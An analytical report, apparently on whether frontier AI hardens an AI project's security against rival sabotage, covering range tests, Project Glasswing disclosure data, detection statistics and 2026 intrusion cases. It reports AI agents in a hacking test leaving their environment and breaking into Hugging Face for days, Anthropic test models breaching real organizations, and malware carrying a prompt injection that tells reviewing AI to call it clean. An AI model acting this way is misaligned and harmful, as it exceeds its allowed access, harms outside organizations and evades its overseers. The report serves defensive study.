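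Zhang and colleagues conclude that system stability explains most of the gap in the teams' scores. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, almost 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working through all seven phases. Two strong competitors did worse after the third and fourth phases, probably because one large software project filled their disks. Another system stopped for good when its main scheduling computer ran out of memory.

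The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proving that flaws existed, with 70.1 points, but got only 14.2 for repairs because of a bug in how its system submitted them. For a project that would rely on AI defenses for years, the reliability of the software around the model might matter as much as the quality of the model.

Accuracy also varied widely. In most systems, more than three-quarters of the submitted repairs were correct, but two teams' rates were 31.7% and 23.3%, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks. A leading project would need people to check repairs of that quality before installing them, which would slow the project down.

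Researchers have since reused the challenge's flaws to compare ways of building repair systems. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) uses Java flaws from recent code changes. Many cannot be fixed with a simple edit because they span several files and require an understanding of how the particular software project works. This choice is useful because flaws in an AI project's own training code are likely to be similar.

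Outside the laboratory, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot programs used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. That is more than any contest has produced, but it is hard to compare with DARPA's result without knowing how long the work took or how much of it people did. The flaws found through Anthropic's Project Glasswing raise similar questions about how many repairs people finish.

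### Finding, exploiting and repairing do not improve together

None of these tests measures all three skills on one scale over time, so comparisons of how fast each skill is improving are rough. The evidence is strongest for exploiting flaws, where it also shows the fastest improvement. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released about ten weeks apart. Irregular's figures suggest that hiding from defenders has improved much less than breaking in.

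There is no comparable series of measurements for repair. In DARPA's final, the teams repaired about 80% of the flaws they found, which suggests that producing a repair was only somewhat harder than finding the flaw. The contest counted a repair as finished when the system submitted it, so the result leaves out the checking and installing that slow defenders down in practice.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. An attack on a range succeeds if the model gets the file or password it was told to get, which a computer can check quickly. A repair has to stop every version of the attack and leave everything else working, and no finite set of tests can prove that. For example, a patch that shuts a program down whenever it receives suspicious data would block the original attack but let a saboteur stop the program at will.

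DARPA's organizers dealt with this by testing repairs against the attacks found by all the teams and checking the repairs by hand after the competition (*PatchIsland*, 2026). Manual checks are slow, so tests of repair are smaller and rarer than tests of attack.

Detection is even harder to score. A tester must count missed intrusions and false alarms over a long period, and include the work of investigating each alarm. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that tests of peak attack skill with million-token budgets are therefore incomplete, and that security teams need to know what an AI can do within a cost limit. For these reasons, AI developers and governments have better numbers for offense than for defense, which probably makes defense look further behind than it is.

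### What range tests leave out

The most important omission is an active defender. In The Last Ones, a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to respond to it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there took 15 hours, so a team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour could have cut the model off. Diario TI reports that the NCSC considers such attacks detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

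In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) say that tests now need active defenders because AI has outgrown simpler settings. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI said in May that it was adding active defenses to its ranges.

The networks also differ from those of a leading state's AI project. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users, or old equipment of the kind large organizations accumulate. A real project has many more people and machines through which an attacker could enter, but it can also afford a full-time security team and isolate its most important systems. It isn't clear which difference matters more, so the result could overstate or understate the danger to a real project.

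None of these ranges had sabotage as its stated goal. The model had to steal data in The Last Ones and gain control of the research section in Zero Energy. The Zero Energy result is relevant because an intruder with administrative control could do serious damage, but it does not show how long that damage would last. Quietly spoiling a training run would do far more harm than deleting files, but the intruder would have to understand the project's methods and stay hidden while the run continued.

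The expected delay per sabotage attempt depends on the probability that the attempt succeeds and the length of the delay if it does. Range tests estimate only the probability, under conditions that favor the attacker. A range built to study sabotage would simulate a training run, let the model try to spoil it, and count the days until the defenders noticed and the run recovered its lost progress.

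## Vulnerability records: does early access to frontier AI harden software?

Unlike range tests, public vulnerability records can partly show whether real software becomes safer when its owner has the best AI. In 2026 Anthropic gave one group of companies a much stronger model than anyone else had, while its terms excluded another group entirely.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, the cloud and software companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also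 admitted more than 40 organizations that it did not name. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organizations joined in June.

Several of these partners supply AI projects with infrastructure such as chips, network equipment and cloud services, and Google also builds frontier AI. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not take part, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Chinese companies' domestic models were weaker. On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for the best public American model and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

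### How Mosk measured the effect

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used this difference in access as a natural experiment. He combined the international list of disclosed flaws with the American and Chinese national databases, which gave him 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. To see which ones attackers had used, he added two catalogs of known attacks, one from the US cyber agency CISA and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

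He then compared the launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, over the six months before the launch and the six months after. This method, difference-in-differences, compares how fast each group's disclosures changed, so it doesn't matter that the American firms already disclosed far more flaws. If the partners' disclosures tripled while the Chinese firms' rose by 20%, the estimated effect of access would be a 150% rise, since 3 / 1.2 = 2.5.

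This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no significant difference in trend before the launch, and no effect when he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier. He also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules in 2026, which would have exaggerated the result. He cannot rule out that Chinese authorities withheld flaws that never reached any public database.

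### More flaws disclosed, and more serious ones

Disclosures by firms with access rose by an estimated 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month on a base of 29. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 45% to 230%. Adding nine Russian firms left the estimate unchanged, but those firms contributed only ten flaws.

Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that allow more damage than the median flaw, also rose, by about 150%. AI is best at finding memory errors, because a crash confirms them, but disclosures of subtler flaws such as missing permission checks rose about as much. That is encouraging for an AI project, because its most damaging errors may never cause a crash.

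How much of this came from Mythos is less clear. The estimate gets smaller when Mosk changes the comparison:

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | about 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name | about 90% |
| All Chinese firms, with the effect of an earlier Claude model separated out | about 60% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms without access at launch, to May 2026 | about 40% |

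The third row matters because Chinese firms could not use any Claude model, including Mythos. It may understate the effect of Mythos, since many partners were already using Mythos in March, when the calculation counts some of the rise as the earlier model's effect. The last row compares the partners with firms such as Oracle and Intel, which could use any public model. It covers only the first two months, when the rise relative to Chinese firms was also modest.

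Based on the credits for each discovery, the average partner's own staff found about 4 published flaws a month before getting access to Mythos and 32 afterward. This is the best evidence that Mythos helped. But unaffiliated researchers without access also tripled their reports to these firms, from about 11 a month to 33. Public AI models probably explain some of that increase, and rival states can use those models too.

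### Repairs kept up, for the flaws that became public

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repair. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers. For the flaws it sent to the partners, his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The main distributors of Linux, the open-source operating system, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for the partners' flaws.

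These figures cover only flaws that companies had already repaired and disclosed. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The 13 firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month, and at that rate 10,000 would take 21 months. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 include flaws in other people's software, but it suggests a large backlog of unpublished flaws.

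The queue of unfixed vulnerabilities is more directly visible in open-source projects. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Glasswing had sent 1,596 findings to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, or 6%. Many of those findings were recent, so the share has probably risen since. A wealthy AI project with its own engineers could fix a much larger share, but it depends on these maintainers for much of the software it runs.

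### What happened to attacks

The share of the partners' flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%. The number of flaws that attackers used did not change significantly, but Mosk could estimate this only against the 26 large non-Chinese firms, so the two results come from different comparisons.

The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall without anyone preventing an attack. If firms publish 300 flaws and attackers use 6, the share is 2%. If firms then publish 900 and attackers still use 6, the share falls by two-thirds. Mosk interprets his own result this way: the added flaws were real, but attackers were not using them.

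Publishing so many more flaws could have given attackers new material, but there is no evidence that it did, although public attack code for the partners' flaws grew by about two-thirds. The estimate for attacks within three months is compatible with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. It also covers only two months of disclosures after the launch, and attackers had probably prepared much of what they used in that period before Mythos existed.

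The attack data are even weaker evidence about sabotage. The catalogs list attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so they would not include a flaw that a state was keeping in reserve for one important operation. A fall in ordinary attacks would not show that the state had lost such flaws.

### What a disclosure says about the flaws that remain

The formula for usable flaws, A × (N − D) / N, depends on N, the total number of flaws, which nobody knows for real software. A company that removes 300 flaws has nearly finished if there were 350 to begin with but has barely started if there were 3,000, and the public record would look the same in both cases.

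A project can estimate N for its own code by running two different models separately on the same version and counting the flaws both find. Biologists estimate the size of wild animal populations in a similar way. Suppose one model finds 200 flaws, another finds 150, and 120 appear on both lists. The first model found 80% of the second model's flaws, so it presumably found about 80% of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 250. Together the models found 230, so about 20 remain. If only 30 flaws appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 1,000, with 680 not yet found.

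The estimate will be too low if both models tend to notice the same easy flaws. Outsiders mostly cannot make this estimate, because public records list each flaw once and don't show how many other searches would have found it. A leading project that runs the test therefore has a much better idea of its own remaining weaknesses than its rival does.

### What single projects report

Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, has the best public record of repeated AI searches for flaws. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. In April, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026), Mythos Preview helped find 271 more before a single release. In November, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that Mozilla rated all 81 high severity. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6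 Astra that OpenAI trained for security work.

These counts cover different severities and amounts of effort, so they don't show whether Firefox is running out of flaws. Some of the 81 may also be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. Even so, the counts make it hard to believe that searching with one frontier model is enough. Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead called the browser one of the "most hardened and scrutinized codebases" at the start of 2026, before any of these searches.

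A rival with a Mythos-level model would probably also have missed most of the 81 flaws. The main danger was that an attacker would be the first to have a model good enough to find them, but this time the defenders were first. The most favorable reading of the Firefox record for a leading project is that each new model lets defenders fix flaws shortly before a rival's next model could find them.

Other results have been less dramatic. Curl's developers reported a single low-severity finding in the 178,000 lines of code that make up their widely used data-transfer program. Either curl has almost no vulnerabilities left after years of intensive testing, or the search missed some, and one result isn't enough to tell which. If the first is true, a better model adds little security to a small program that its owners have tested for years, and a project should choose such programs where it can.

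Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects internet traffic, says one prompt does not cover a large codebase because a model can keep only a limited amount of text in view and tends to follow a few leads per request. A project with 10 million lines of code, divided into pieces of 2,000 lines, needs 5,000 searches, or 25,000 if it searches each piece separately for five kinds of flaw. People or software must then combine the results and remove duplicates. An organization can therefore have the best model and still search most of its code badly.

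False alarms seem to be a smaller problem than they used to be. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review by two European Union cyber agencies in which frontier models examined 27 software projects. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 findings they assessed. That figure excludes any findings they had not assessed, and OpenAI is citing a result favorable to its own product.

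In the report most relevant to sabotage, Help Net Security says OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to examine its own systems, including the infrastructure it uses to train models. In controlled tests, AI agents combined flaws to break out of isolated environments and run code on the computers hosting them. OpenAI then patched software, tightened network restrictions and reported flaws to its suppliers. OpenAI thus used its lead for defense, as the first hypothesis predicts. But its infrastructure still had serious flaws in late 2026, months after a security incident had led the company to strengthen it.

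### Where the advantage leaks

Repairs to shared software protect the rival too. OpenAI cites an estimate that open source underpins 70–90% of modern software, and any Chinese company can install the same Firefox and Linux fixes as an American one. This matters less to a leader that mainly fears sabotage, because its own copy is still protected, but the leader gives up the chance to use the same flaws against the rival. Both states' projects become harder to sabotage, which weakens MAIM.

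The outside researchers whom Mosk followed also spread the benefit to other companies. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They also reported more flaws in Chinese products, though that estimate rests on few researchers. The leader gains if these researchers move to its smaller suppliers' code, but it also loses people who search for flaws differently from its AI.

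Published repairs create a more serious problem, because attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. Suppose a project's suppliers publish 100 relevant patches a month and the project takes 10 days to install each one. Its systems would then contain about 33 publicly known flaws at any time. If AI doubles the number of patches, the figure rises to 67, and the project must halve its installation time to bring it back to 33. Isolated networks tend to receive patches late, so they would have more unpatched flaws.

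A company that makes the software can avoid this by fixing its own machines before it publishes the patch. Google and Microsoft can do so for their own products, but a project that only buys software usually learns of a flaw at the same time as attackers. A leading state could reduce this disadvantage by warning its AI project early about flaws that Glasswing-style programs find, but the warnings could leak.

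### Restricted release

Like Anthropic, OpenAI limited access, introducing two tiers for approved defenders in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, which is meant for finding flaws and testing attacks.

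Restricting access to a frontier model delays a rival only if weaker models cannot do the same work. Vidoc Security, which sells security services, tested this in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026). It reproduced key parts of several Mythos discoveries using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The flaws were already public and patched, which made them easier to find than unknown ones. Vidoc concluded that public models could not yet do this reliably.

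Vetting can also be light. Tim Fernholz of TechCrunch, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes an engineer, Max Justicz, who took two hours to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, using the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Justicz said he had joined by uploading a photo of his driver's license. A foreign intelligence service could probably do the same. Justicz also thought OpenAI had recently made the tier less useful for finding flaws, and security professionals complained to Fernholz that such limits hold defenders back while attackers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

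The complaint is strongest for small suppliers. A frontier developer always has full access to its own model, so it loses nothing when access is restricted, but the maintainer of a minor dependency may get a weakened model or none.

### The defender's window and China's expected catch-up

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on October 21, 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive tools become widely available. Greg Brockman, the company's president, made the same case that summer in *The Defender's Window*, writing that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best models on cyber skills. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

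The claim nearly reverses the closing-window argument, since here the defenders must act early, before attackers' tools improve. Both can be true of the same project, and which side runs out of time depends on how quickly the project repairs its software. Brockman reports that OpenAI's model found 13 issues in his own website in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. He alone owned the site and could approve every change, whereas most organizations are more like the open-source maintainers with 1,596 reports and 97 fixes.

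OpenAI has an interest in claiming that defenders have little time, because it sells the tools it urges them to adopt quickly. The claim also helps justify the company's decisions about who gets access. But independent evidence also shows that rivals' models trail by months rather than years.

CSIS estimates that China will catch up within a year, by about the middle of 2027, if it has not already. The estimate summarizes other assessments and adds no new measurement, and its range is so wide that planners can use it only by assuming the early end. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the report, and a Google representative was among the outside experts who commented on it. Google is a Glasswing partner and would benefit from the report's main recommendation, that governments and companies adopt AI-based defenses quickly. A short estimate of China's lag makes that recommendation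 more urgent.

American intelligence agencies have sometimes kept new software flaws secret for their own spying. CSIS argues that they should keep none of the flaws they find while reviewing new frontier models secret, because a competitor could discover the same ones within months. The proposal applies to any leading state. A government that keeps such a flaw secret leaves its own AI project exposed to it for as long as the project runs the affected software.

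## Intrusion cases: how well does AI detect and stop an attack in progress?

A project that fixes most of its flaws will still have some left, and a capable rival may find one. The project can then limit the damage only by noticing the intruder and acting before the sabotage takes effect. AI has made intrusions easier to notice, but in the most closely documented case of 2026, the victim's staff reacted late even though its systems had produced a warning.

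### Why rare events defeat anomaly detection

Anomaly detection software learns the usual pattern of activity from records such as who logs in, which programs run and which machines exchange data. It then scores each new event by how far it departs from that pattern and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Because it needs no description of an attack, it can catch methods nobody has seen before. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, questions how reliable such systems remain when skilled attackers keep adapting to them.

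A harder problem is that malicious events are extremely rare. Suppose a project's systems generate 10 million events a day, 10 of them malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious ones. The table is based on analysts spending 10 minutes on each alert and working eight hours a day.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Analysts needed |
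|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% | about 209 |
| 0.01% | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% | about 21 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% | 2 or 3 |

A detector described as 99% accurate can therefore produce just one real alert in every thousand. Catching every attack would add only one real alert every ten days, while cutting false alarms a hundredfold would leave few enough alerts for a small team to review.

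Cutting false alerts usually means raising the detector's threshold, which loses some true alerts too. That loss matters less because an intrusion consists of many events and the defender needs to notice only one. For example, a detector with an independent 50% chance of catching each of ten malicious events would catch at least one 99.9% of the time. The chances might not be independent if the intruder used a real employee's account, since all ten events might look normal.

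### What AI review of alerts adds

An AI model can read each alert in context, as an analyst would, and check whether a software update or a new employee explains it. If the model dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones, the 10,000 false alerts in the first row fall to 100, and nine or ten true ones remain. At an assumed 10 cents each, the reviews cost about $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a frontier AI project.

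AI can also connect alerts that mean little separately. Suppose the 10 million events come from 10,000 machines, so each machine produces one false alert a day on average. If all ten malicious events happen on one machine, it shows about 11 alerts. By chance, some machine would show ten or more false alerts only about once in two and a half years. If the intruder spreads the events over ten machines, each shows about two alerts, but about 2,600 harmless machines also show at least two. A model could still find the intruder by noticing that one account had used all ten machines, which analysts checking alerts one at a time would probably miss. The gain is smaller in practice because false alerts come in bursts, for instance after a faulty update.

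Intruders can also try to mislead the reviewing model. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes malware, found by the security vendor Check Point, containing a message that asked any AI examining it to report it as clean. Both models Check Point tested ignored the message. Cloudflare later tested the idea on seven models and found that subtle deception could work. A project should therefore keep at least one check that doesn't depend on a model reading text an intruder may have written.

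Acting on an alert is harder to automate than reading it. In OpenSec, a February 2026 test that Tech Trenches cites, AI agents responded to simulated incidents in which the evidence contained misleading instructions. GPT-5.2 took steps to contain a threat in every episode, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 62.5% of episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%. Every model identified the real threat when it acted, so the problem was that they acted too readily. Newer models may do better, but at these rates an agent that could halt training runs would often halt them wrongly.

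Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* recommends letting AI take only actions that do limited harm or are easy to reverse, and leaving disruptive decisions to people. Recorded Future sells AI security tools, but the advice suits an AI project well. For example, suspending one account for an hour does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

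In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, with some of their safeguards turned off, and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack.

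Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13. Most failed, according to the company's timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on the busiest day, Saturday, July 11, or more than five a minute. At 22:43 UTC that evening, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several clusters. Their last action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access.

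The agents had administrator access for about 39 hours. According to Tech Trenches, they tried destructive commands only in a mode that reports what a command would do without running it. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A saboteur with the same access could have done serious damage on Saturday night.

Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion before it acted. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts, and says that the connection between several signals revealed the intrusion. Accounts of the delay differ. According to noze, nobody had connected the signals while the attack was running. According to Recorded Future, the AI did connect them, but the company's process did not rate the result as serious enough to wake the response team in time. Recorded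 Future's account fits the disclosure better, and Hugging Face's fix also supports it, since a serious alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Once the team responded, it closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, as any competent security team would. The company found the volume of evidence unusual, with the few successful actions hidden among thousands of failures.

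When Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, it also did not know who had attacked it or which model had powered the agents. It learned on July 20, when OpenAI got in touch after finding Hugging Face credentials among files its own agents had left behind. A state that had sabotaged a rival would not come forward like this. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A victim that responded as fast as the agents moved would have had to decide who was responsible without OpenAI's information. CNAS warns that fully automated attacks could undermine people's ability to de-escalate.

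### When safeguards refuse to help the defender

The investigators first gave the attack records to leading models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

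The company says that AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days. According to noze, the fuller analysis found about four times as many exposed secrets as a simple search of the records. Finding the additional secrets matters because an intruder can return with any stolen credential that the victim fails to replace.

Such refusals are mainly a problem for a frontier developer's suppliers because, unlike the developer, they don't have unrestricted access to its model. An attack that lasts a few days leaves little time to apply for a vetted-access program, so a supplier needs approval in advance or an open-weight model ready to run. An American supplier using a Chinese model to defend against a Chinese operation would have to trust that model not to overlook the attack. Hugging Face reports no such problem with GLM-5.2.

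Open-weight models give attackers the same freedom. Tech Trenches reports that safeguards did little to impede AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as attackers. Hugging Face stressed that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The practical remedy is to identify defenders before an emergency.

### Alerts that OpenAI did not follow up

OpenAI is a closer stand-in for a leading state's project than Hugging Face is, and it was slower to recognize what was happening. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a series of earlier warnings:

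- On June 26, agents in the same kind of test gained control of an internal service that supplies software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 4, heavy use by the agents made the service fail. Responders investigating the resulting alert found that an intruder had administrator-level control, and took the service offline on July 5.
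- OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had reached the public internet by another route.
- On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests. OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face's announcement the following day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on the signs. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But its staff had an innocent explanation, because a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. A saboteur could hide behind the strange activity a project already expects from its own experiments. The project can counter this by listing which machines each test may touch and treating activity anywhere else as an intrusion until someone explains it.

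Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations. The State of AI reports that the earliest dated from April and that two of the three victims had not noticed. Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, also went about three months without noticing.

### Why slight damage to a training run looks like an ordinary fault

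The July 4 failure helped OpenAI's responders because people notice when a service stops working. A saboteur trying to quietly spoil a training run would avoid causing such a failure, so the defender would have to distinguish small losses in quality from normal variation in training.

Suppose a finished model's test score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, for harmless reasons, and sabotage lowers it by 1 point. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a project would need about 25 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and no project can repeat a three-month run 25 times. It would detect a 6-point loss from a single run about nine times in ten. The saboteur therefore has a reason to keep the damage small, which also limits the delay it causes.

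Repeating parts of the calculation gives clearer evidence, because the project knows what the answer should be. If a saboteur has altered 1% of a run's steps and the project repeats 500 randomly chosen steps on separate machines, it has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one altered step. This method detects interference with the machines but not altered training code or data, because the repeated steps would reproduce the error. To detect those changes, the project needs trusted copies of the code and data to compare against, and a record of who changed what.

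False alerts are a bigger problem when looking for sabotage in a training run than when looking for intrusions. An intrusion detector processes millions of events a day and can learn from its mistakes, but a project completes only a few very large training runs a year, so it has little record of what a normal one looks like.

### Campaigns by states and single operators

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign by a group linked to China. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* notes that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets. An AI supplier such as Anthropic can see requests concerning many targets at once, while each victim sees only the activity on its own network.

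That visibility protects a leading project only while its rivals use its products. If a trailing state runs its own model or an open-weight one, the leader can't monitor how the model is used. GTG-1002 was also an attempt to steal information, so it doesn't show how quickly anyone would notice sabotage.

The other case AI Era describes is a breach of nine Mexican government targets, which the security vendor Gambit Security disclosed in February 2026. One operator, whom investigators have not linked to any state, used two AI platforms over about seven weeks. The case is stronger evidence that AI lets one person do a team's work than that states have adopted autonomous tools. It also shows that an AI-assisted intruder can keep up an attack on ordinary government networks for weeks.

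### How fast intruders move, and how fast defenders respond

The available figures cover a few incidents and come mostly from the organizations involved. The first two rows below come from a case that the security vendor Sysdig recorded. The case is recounted on ZeroHunt, an unsigned blog. Sysdig sells detection tools, so it benefits from alarming numbers.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Sysdig case: copying a database | 113 seconds |
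| Sysdig case: from obtaining credentials to first using them | 48 minutes |
| Hugging Face: from administrator access to the agents' last action | about 39 hours |
| OpenAI, June: from control of the package service to the first alert | 1 day |
| OpenAI, June: from control of the package service to taking it offline | 9 days |
| OpenAI, July: from reaching the internet to the alert that led to a full response | 11 days |

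GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours on AISI's simulated Zero Energy network, which is an independent measure of attack speed. The agents spent 39 hours at Hugging Face, long enough for two such runs. A team that could respond within half an hour at any time would have interrupted the Sysdig intruder during the 48-minute pause, but not during the copying.

Some security professionals think the emphasis on speed is misplaced. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that "machine speed" describes a very small subset of attacks, and that most criminals buy ready-made services because these are cheaper and work better than AI they would have to maintain. According to Tech Trenches, the Google-owned security vendor Mandiant also concluded that most intrusions still result from human and systemic failures. Lohn similarly distinguishes tactical steps that happen at network speed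 from operations that unfold more slowly.

How much detection helps against sabotage depends on the kind of damage. Detection can do little about deleted files, which backups restore, but sabotage that quietly spoils a training run continues for as long as the run does, so the defender has weeks to notice. If the project can return to a clean saved copy, the delay is roughly the time the sabotage went unnoticed plus the time needed to rebuild. Finding the fault after 3 days instead of 45 would then save the project six weeks.

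### Does detection increasingly favor the defender?

Some forecasts that defenders will eventually gain the advantage, such as the Irregular Warfare Initiative's, emphasize better detection. The Hugging Face case partly supports them, because an AI agent that tries everything gives defenders many chances to detect it. If each action had a 0.1% chance of raising an alert, 17,600 actions would raise about 18 alerts. Irregular's finding that newer models have improved much less at hiding than at breaking in is also consistent with these forecasts.

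A patient state operation might take 50 careful actions. If each had the same 0.1% chance of raising an alert, the operation would raise none 95% of the time. The July agents were noisy because of how they worked, but a rival's intelligence service could instead use AI to prepare privately and then do very little inside the target. Tech Trenches also reports the NCSC's view that models released before March 2026 would usually trigger obvious alerts, but only on networks with strong monitoring and staff able to respond.

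The leader's advantage in computing power may help less with detecting attacks than with finding flaws. According to Tech Trenches's summary of *Beyond Success Rate*, AI attackers improved when they used more computation, but AIs investigating security records did not improve in the same way. Investigation depended more on disciplined tool use and on choosing which records to examine. A project with a better model and ten times the chips could still be slow to detect an intrusion if it monitors the wrong machines.

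Whether a leader keeps up therefore depends heavily on organization, such as who may cut a connection at night and how long it takes to reach that person. OpenAI now recommends that organizations continuously test their defenses with their own attacking agents. If a project also measured how long its staff took to act on each alert, and had some of the agents operate as stealthily as a state attacker would, it could estimate its own exposure better than it could from any published incident.

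## Supply-chain cases: how far do outside software dependencies limit hardening?

A leading project can run attacking agents against its own network, but it cannot do the same to the companies and volunteers who write most of the software it uses. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder compromises one of these suppliers and reaches its customers through the supplier's ordinary updates. The project could therefore repair every flaw in its own code and still install an update that an intruder had altered.

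### What a project inherits from its suppliers

Much outside code arrives as packages, ready-made software that developers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A package usually runs with the same permissions as the program that uses it, so a malicious update to an obscure package can read or change whatever that program can. Packages also depend on other packages, so engineers who pick 100 may end up running 2,000, most of which nobody on the project has read.

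Compromised build tools, which turn source code into a running program, can do more harm still, because they can alter the finished program without changing the source code. Commercial software is hard to inspect because it usually comes without its source code. A cloud service runs on the supplier's machines, so the customer cannot inspect it at all and the supplier can change it at any time. AISI built its Zero Energy range without cloud services, but it says in a comment quoted by Help Net Security that such a network is unusual today, because most organizations use outside companies for identity checks and security tools.

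In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and some customers needed days to recover. The crash was accidental, but a saboteur who controlled such a supplier's updates could try to cause the same kind of delay.

### How the number of packages changes the risk

Suppose a project uses 2,000 outside packages, and each has a 0.01% chance per year of delivering a malicious update. If the risks are independent, the chance that none delivers one in a given year is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one malicious update. With 200 packages, that chance is about 2%.

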